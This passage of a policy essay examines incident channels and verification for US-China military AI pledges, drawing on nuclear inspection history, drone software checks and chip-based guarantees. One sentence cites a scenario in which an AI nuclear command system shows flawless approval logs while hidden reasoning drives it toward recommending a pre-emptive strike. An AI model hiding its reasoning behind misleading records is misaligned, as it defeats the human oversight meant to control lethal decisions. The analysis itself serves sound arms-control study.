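The November exchange seems to have settled none of this. Bessent had hoped to use the summit in Shenzhen to build the notification channel and compare standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the promised exchange as the leaders' own meeting there; if so, it took place on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the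 definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither side has explained how the human involvement that Bessent described would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate expert session or a working channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

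Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, evaluates these arrangements as confidence-building measures and argues that they should not be judged as arms control. They do not limit what either country develops, change the balance of AI power between them, or include verification or enforcement.

Her distinction means that an incident channel can be worth having even if both countries keep building autonomous weapons as fast as they can and neither trusts the other's promises about war. It also means that a government should not present the channel as a limit on military AI. A confidence-building measure still has to work, though, and a line can't work if nobody knows who operates it.

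### An uncrewed vessel rams a frigate

Suppose two rival navies have an incidents agreement that covers uncrewed vessels, with duty officers at both headquarters. At two in the morning, one navy's uncrewed patrol vessel, which has been shadowing the other's frigate, turns and rams it, killing three sailors. Five more vessels of the same type are within 30 kilometres.

| Time after the collision | The vessel's owner reports | The frigate's side reports | Through whom |
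|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Whether anyone now controls the vessel | Its position and damage, and how close other vessels may come before it fires | The frigate's captain and the owner's control room |
| 1 hour | That nobody ordered the ramming, and that the other five vessels have stopped | Casualties, and that its helicopters are on a rescue | Duty officers at naval headquarters |
| 3 hours | What it will say in public | What it will say in public | Defence ministers |
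| 6 hours | The software version and a digital fingerprint of the vessel's log | That it will preserve the wreckage and its own radar records | Naval headquarters |
| 24 hours | A provisional account of the cause | Questions, and any evidence against that account | Naval attachés and engineers |
| 30 days | Its full findings, and what it has changed | Whether it accepts them | A special meeting of the yearly review |

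The captain's most urgent question is whether the other five vessels will attack. Stopping them would be more convincing than a denial from the owner, because a denial is easy to make even if it is false, while stopping the vessels requires the owner to give something up. The frigate's side also needs to explain its helicopters, which could look like the start of a reprisal, as Johnson's aircraft could have in 1967.

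In the first hours the owner should not call the collision a malfunction, because it does not yet know the cause. India made this mistake in March 2022, after one of its cruise missiles flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between their armies to warn it immediately. Two days later India blamed a "technical malfunction" during maintenance, but in August it dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. India had refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation, and the changed explanation made that refusal look worse.

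The most obvious proof of a malfunction is the vessel's log, but the owner could edit it. A digital fingerprint, known as a hash, makes this harder. It is a short string of characters that a standard program computes from a file, and changing even one digit of the file produces a completely different string. The owner gives the other side the log's hash at the sixth hour, which reveals practically nothing about the log's contents. When the owner hands over the log a month later, the other side computes the hash again and compares the two. If they match, nobody has changed the log since the sixth hour.

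An owner could still have forged the log in the first six hours. The agreement could therefore require uncrewed vessels to transmit a new hash every minute while near the other side's ships. The owner would then have to start the forgery before the collision, which only a government that had planned the ramming would do.

Engineers could also feed the vessel's recorded sensor data into the same version of its software while the other side watched. If the simulated vessel also steered into the frigate, that would support the owner's account. It would not rule out that someone, possibly a hacker from a third country, had planted the fault on purpose.

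The frigate's own records are the best way to expose a false claim, because the other vessel's owner cannot alter them. If the owner blames a jammed rudder, the radar track should show a steady curve, and two course corrections to follow the frigate would rule out a jam. If the owner blames false satellite signals, the frigate's receivers should have picked them up too. A burst of coded radio traffic just before the turn would be suspicious, though it might be routine.

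A pattern of accidents can also give a government away. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the owner has 20 such vessels at sea every day and that its test records predict one accidental collision per 2,000 days at sea for each vessel. The fleet should then have one every 100 days, or 0.3 in a month. If accidents are independent, the chance of three or more in one month is

1 − e^(−0.3) × (1 + 0.3 + 0.3²/2) ≈ 0.4%.

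Three collisions in a month, all with the ships of one rival, would therefore need a better explanation than bad luck. A faulty update could explain them, because it would reach every vessel at once and so the accidents would not be independent. But the owner could show when it installed the update, and should have withdrawn it after the first collision. This check works only if the two sides have already exchanged test results, which Kahl's documents about process would not provide.

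### Objections to such measures

The Chinese comparison with seat belts points to a real danger. If "malfunction" is an acceptable excuse, a navy can send poorly tested vessels close to a rival's ships, or ram one deliberately to see how the rival responds. The remedy is to make the owner pay for the damage, whatever the cause. International space law already does this for damage on the ground. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars, and Canada did not have to prove negligence. An incidents agreement could also require the owner to keep every vessel of the same type in port until it has found the fault, so a navy that claimed a malfunction would lose the use of those vessels in the meantime.

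That penalty strengthens another objection, that reports of failures reveal weaknesses. An enemy who learns that a certain pattern of lights confuses a vessel's cameras can use that pattern in a war. Kahl acknowledges that openness may create security vulnerabilities and fears of espionage. Navies can limit the damage by reporting what a system did and whether they have stopped it, but withholding the technical cause, at least until they have fixed it. The other side is then less able to check the explanation. That is probably acceptable after a collision without casualties, but after three deaths the frigate's government will want more information.

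Horowitz and Scharre concede that military talks are hardest to hold when they are most needed, and China's conduct in 2022 and 2023 supports this. The Cold War arrangements that lasted best were the ones officers used all the time. Launch notices went out every year, even when relations were bad. But if a hotline goes unused until a crisis, a government can easily show anger by not answering. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore want Washington and Beijing to acquire "a habit of talking".

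For the new channel, this would mean sending a daily test message and regular notices of exercises, and staffing it with officers who can reply to a standard alert without asking their leaders first. They could simply reply "received, checking, our other vessels have stopped". China would have to give its officers that authority in advance, and nothing it has published since September suggests that it has.

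## Checking whether a pledge is being kept

Many breaches of an AI pledge would leave none of the evidence that a collision at sea does. When an uncrewed vessel rams a frigate, both governments know that something has happened, and they have a log and a radar track to argue about. But a government that had promised to have a person approve every attack could quietly stop doing so, and its rival would see the same drones as before. Methods of verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, took decades to develop for nuclear weapons, and they worked largely because missiles are big enough to spot.

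### How nuclear inspection developed

Under the later US-Soviet treaties, each side told the other how many missiles and bombers it had and where it kept them. The other side checked these declarations with satellites and on-site inspections. The declarations were useful even though a government could lie in them, because the detail made lies easier to expose. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that if Russia reports the number of missiles at each base, a visit to a single base can prove the report false. If it reported only a national total, inspectors would have to know about many of its bases before they could challenge that total.

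The inspectors' work was mostly simple. They counted missiles, compared serial numbers and measured things with tape measures. Teams of 30 foreign monitors lived outside a few missile factories and checked anything leaving that was large enough to hide a banned missile, but they never entered the factories.

Counting rules set the number of warheads to record when inspectors could not easily verify the real number. START I, signed in 1991, assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Under New START, inspectors could count the actual warheads on a missile, but the treaty counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, even though an American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Both sides knew the bomber figure was wrong, but inspectors could apply it without looking inside the aircraft.

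Nuclear inspections developed slowly. In 1972 the Soviet Union refused them because it feared spying, so the first agreements limiting missiles relied on satellites and other intelligence alone. The United States and the Soviet Union first tried inspections on medium-range missiles, under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and extended them to long-range missiles in 1991. IAEA inspections also expanded gradually, from research reactors alone to all the nuclear sites that a country declared.

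After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA discovered that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones IAEA inspectors had been visiting. This failure led dozens of governments to agree to let inspectors look for undeclared sites as well. Earlier negotiators had left this out partly because they thought no government would accept inspectors going wherever they liked.

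Governments accepted inspections because the rules limited what inspectors could learn. Hosts escorted them everywhere and checked their equipment. The US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties allowed only 10 to 28 inspections a year. Under New START, crews put soft covers over warheads before inspectors counted them, which hid the warheads' design but not their number. The nuclear powers also volunteered their civilian plants for IAEA inspection, which eased other countries' fears that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage.

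Baker finds no known major failure by the strongest verification system of each kind, though few governments have seriously tested these systems. One was Russia, which the United States accused of secretly developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. American intelligence found the missile without the treaty's inspections, which had ended more than a decade earlier.

No inspector has checked a no-first-use pledge, because it concerns a decision a leader has not yet made. Rivals have judged such pledges by a country's military posture, for instance by whether it stores its warheads apart from its missiles. A pledge not to use AI weapons first would have the same problem, and a country's AI posture would be much harder to see.

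### Why software is harder to inspect

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two were hard to tell apart from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts used a radiation detector to distinguish the missiles by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Anyone trained to use the detector could check the result.

No comparable instrument exists for AI, because autonomy on many drones is only a setting. Some researchers try to predict what an AI model will do by studying its internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz consider these methods too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with data centres. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can measure whether the uranium is suited to a reactor or a bomb, but a forbidden computation leaves no physical trace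 that distinguishes it from a permitted one.

It is hard to tell AI-enabled weapons from ordinary ones, and military software from civilian software. Colin Kahl, in the essays Sisson introduces, calls this the double-distinguishability problem. More openness could ease it, but the openness needed to prove compliance may also expose secrets.

In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe studied this conflict in 24 older technologies that states have used to arm themselves. For each, they asked how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely if military and civilian versions look alike. When a technology is widely used, a close look also reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

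| | The technology has few uses | The technology is everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: good prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: states can watch from a distance but resist close inspection |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: needs close inspection, which states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

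Nuclear technology is harder to verify than people sometimes suppose, because the same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material. But an inspector at an enrichment plant sees little besides enrichment, while one who reads a drone's software could learn how it resists jamming and how it recognises a tank, which would help the inspector's own army hide its tanks.

Vaynman and Volpe's findings apply closely to AI weapons, but they do not prove that agreement is impossible. Drones and cyber weapons are also fairly new and very useful, so governments might have refused to limit them even if inspection had been easy.

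### Inspecting a thousand drones

Inspectors seldom have time to check everything, so they choose items at random. Suppose a country has 1,000 drones and has secretly put forbidden software on 20 of them. If inspectors examine 100 drones at random, the chance that they miss all 20 is

(900/1000) × (899/999) × … × (881/981) ≈ 0.12,

so they have about an 88% chance of finding at least one. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for 90 to 95% with the most sensitive nuclear material. Here, examining 140 drones would be enough to reach 95%. If the country had put the software on only five drones, examining 100 would expose it just 41% of the time, though five drones would also be of little use.

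Suppose that all 1,000 drones are clean on the day of the visit, but technicians install the forbidden software on 20 of them the next morning. The inspectors could not have caught this even by examining every drone. The technicians could also install it on many more, since, as Lamberth and Scharre observe, updating software is far quicker and easier than building another missile.

An inspection gives assurance only until the owner has had time to undo what the inspectors saw. The IAEA visits most sites every one, three or twelve months, depending on how soon a country could turn the material there into a bomb. A military could change the drones at a base overnight, so by the same reasoning inspectors would have to visit every night.

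Lamberth and Scharre suggest fitting weapons with devices that alert inspectors whenever the software changes. But these devices would also report innocent changes. If an army improved its drones' navigation just before a war, its rival could mistake the update for a breach. They also suggest building the permitted code into hardware that no update can alter. But few armies would want a weapon they could not update. Drone makers in Ukraine, for example, constantly revise their software to get past new jamming.

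A compromise would be to make only the firing circuit permanent, so that the drone could not attack without an approval code, whatever the rest of its software did. Engineers could still change the navigation freely, but to remove the restriction they would have to break a seal and replace the part behind it. Random inspections would be useful again, because the seal would still be broken when inspectors arrived. The drawback is that the drone could not attack when jamming blocked the approval code, which is when the army most wants it to act alone.

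### What other checks would show

Drafters can also restrict something visible instead of software, which is hard to observe. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that governments that fear swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles because it was harder to check which ones carried nuclear warheads.

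The drawback of such a ban is that it prohibits far more than the autonomous weapons people fear. Small piloted drones are among the most effective weapons in Ukraine, and neither side would give them up to be rid of autonomous ones. Small drones are also easy to hide. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 of them into Russia on lorries and attacked several bomber bases. Limits on visible features work better for larger systems. For example, two countries could agree that uncrewed vessels in a disputed strait will carry no missile launchers. Patrol aircraft could check this, although a country determined to cheat could disguise a launcher as a shipping container.

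Rules about behaviour, such as a minimum distance between uncrewed vessels and the other side's ships, need no inspectors because each navy can check them on its own radar. They don't work for systems that outsiders can't observe, including AI in nuclear command. Good conduct is also evidence only about the software running at the time, so a vessel that has kept its distance for a year may behave differently after an update.

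Kahl's proposal to exchange testing procedures would give each side some idea of how careful the other is. The documents might show whether engineers test a drone under jamming, how many mistakes they tolerate and who can reject a system, but not whether they followed the procedure or whether the drones in service run the version that passed. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the tested version with the software on a few drones, but every small correction would produce a new fingerprint, so a mismatch would prove very little.

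A secure log of human authorisation comes closest to checking what an approval pledge promises. Before an attack, an officer would approve a specific target with a personal digital key. A recorder would store the time, the target, the picture the officer saw and how long the officer looked at it. If one officer approved 200 targets in ten minutes, the log would show that the approval was a formality. This would partly meet Sun Chenghao's demand that the credibility of human control "must be demonstrable".

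Such a log can still mislead, because it proves only that the key was used. A program could have used it, or an officer who did not understand the situation. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI-enabled nuclear command system that displays perfect logs of secure approvals while its hidden reasoning leads it to recommend a pre-emptive strike. The recorder should therefore be a simple device, separate from the system it records.

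Armies would also refuse to hand over complete logs, because these would reveal how they choose targets. An agreement could instead require a government to release only the log of a disputed attack, and treat the attack as unapproved if the government did not. Similarly, the IAEA can report a country to the UN Security Council because it cannot verify that the country is complying, even without proof of a weapons programme. But in a war with hundreds of drone attacks a day, each side would soon dispute all of the other's attacks.

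Investigating after an incident has a great advantage over the other methods because the investigators may have the weapon itself. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of a captured Russian drone, the V2U, and reported that it could find and select targets by itself using a computer module from the American company Nvidia. Examining such a module can show what a drone could do, but not whether it was choosing its own target when it attacked. Software may also fail in ways that its makers can't explain. Fujimoto and Benz worry that a government will find it very hard to calm the other side if it can't explain an accident convincingly or promise that it won't happen again.

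### Controls on computing hardware

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the chips in data centres. Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI training could become as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear arms control. The preparation would include secure ways to inspect chips without exposing what companies run on them, and a modest first system that governments could extend later, as they did with the IAEA.

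*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) has since set out in more detail what such a system would need. It proposes six largely independent layers, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another. Three rely on security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying.

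Whistleblower programmes could start soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise calls hardware-based checks feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice". Whistleblowing also wouldn't constrain all states equally, because an engineer who reports a breach usually risks much more in a dictatorship than in a democracy.

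Large data centres are easier to find than small ones, as was true of missiles. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones are harder to distinguish from other buildings. The research group Epoch AI looked only for large sites and has located data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, the search for hidden data centres will fail before chip tracking does.

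Hardly any of this would help check a pledge about drones. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to evade the rules, mentions autonomous weapons only as a separate subject for agreement.

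Chip controls could be more useful for the large models that armed forces use to recommend targets or break into networks. Baker gives the example of a rule requiring developers to train large models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a developer had complied. But running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and once an army has a copy, inspectors can learn little from chip controls about how the army uses it.

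In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a small "guarantee processor" to an AI chip, which would let the owner prove certain facts about what the chip has done or will do. They think similar guarantees could eventually cover military machines as well as data centres.

Each side would suspect the other of building a secret weakness into the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. They would also test a random sample of the finished devices. If inspectors tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of catching a cheat who had tampered with 1,000 devices. Sampling works better here than with drone software because nobody can alter a sealed chip with an overnight update. But a device that locks itself, which is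 a nuisance in a data centre, could be fatal in a missile battery under attack, so commanders would probably reject it even if they trusted the design.

### Would only democracies keep their word?

Some critics consider these difficulties reason enough to reject any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that the United States would keep to a treaty because of the rule of law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China ignored it. They add that China is behind in the best models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down.

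They also call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime", because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon. (By their own account, Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this passage.)

One of their historical examples, Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, does not support their point about verification. As they acknowledge, the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond, so better inspectors would have made no difference.

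Fujimoto and Benz also cite the Soviet Union, which is a much stronger example. It joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The United States had already ended its own. Fujimoto and Benz see close parallels between biology and AI, since both involve private companies, widespread skills and technology with mostly peaceful uses. Decades of talks have failed to add formal verification to the convention, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify.

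Honest states may also relax too much. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, recalls that after the naval treaty of 1922 Britain and the United States did not build all the ships it allowed. That left them less able to deter Japan in the 1930s. The example is more persuasive because Péczeli favours arms control.

But the Soviet programme broke a ban on having a weapon. A no-first-use pledge lets both sides keep the weapon, so a rival can gain an advantage only by using it, and the victim may then notice and respond. Péczeli makes this argument about a promise not to launch cyber operations against nuclear command systems. Such a promise would be hard to verify, but the threat of a response in kind could still deter a breach if the victim could tell who was responsible.

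Some restraints have lasted with little or no formal checking. Lamberth and Scharre mention that the United States and the Soviet Union, without a formal agreement, showed restraint in deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on nuclear warheads had no verification of its own. According to Baker, American intelligence concluded that it could not confidently verify Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections ended, but expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal cost too much to maintain. These cases suggest only that governments can do without inspectors when they would rather not have the weapon, or when the other side could respond to it.

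Pledges on AI differ a good deal in how far they meet those conditions:

| Pledge | What a rival could check beforehand | Would a breach show? |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomous attacks on people | Almost nothing | The attack would, but not who or what chose the target |
| A person approves every attack | Testing procedures and the design of the logs | Only if the owner released an honest log |
| No swarms of 50 or more armed drones | Roughly how many drones the other side buys | Often, though witnesses might miscount |
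| No physical attacks on listed sites | Very little | Yes, almost immediately |
| No entry into listed control systems | Its own networks, for intruders | Only if it found the intruder |
| A person decides on any nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Probably not, and far too late |

The pledge to spare listed sites is the easiest to check, because it doesn't matter what software the attacker used. The pledge about nuclear launch is almost impossible to check, but most leaders have their own reasons to keep it. The pledge on autonomous attacks against people is hard to check, because a government that used an autonomous weapon could claim that a pilot had chosen the target. Governments also have less reason of their own to keep it, because armies increasingly want these weapons.

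Even an unmistakable breach can be hard to prove in public. Péczeli notes that a government may be unable to share its evidence without revealing how its spies obtained it. Its allies then have to take its word, and the accused government can deny the breach.

Dodge and Hochberg's warning matters most when a government could gain from breaking its pledge before anyone could respond. If 10,000 autonomous drones hunting soldiers could break through a front line in one night, the right to respond in kind the next morning would be of little use. If they could capture only a few villages, a careful government could accept the risk. No army has yet tried an attack on that scale, so a government that signs such a pledge should keep funding defences against the weapons it has promised not to use first.
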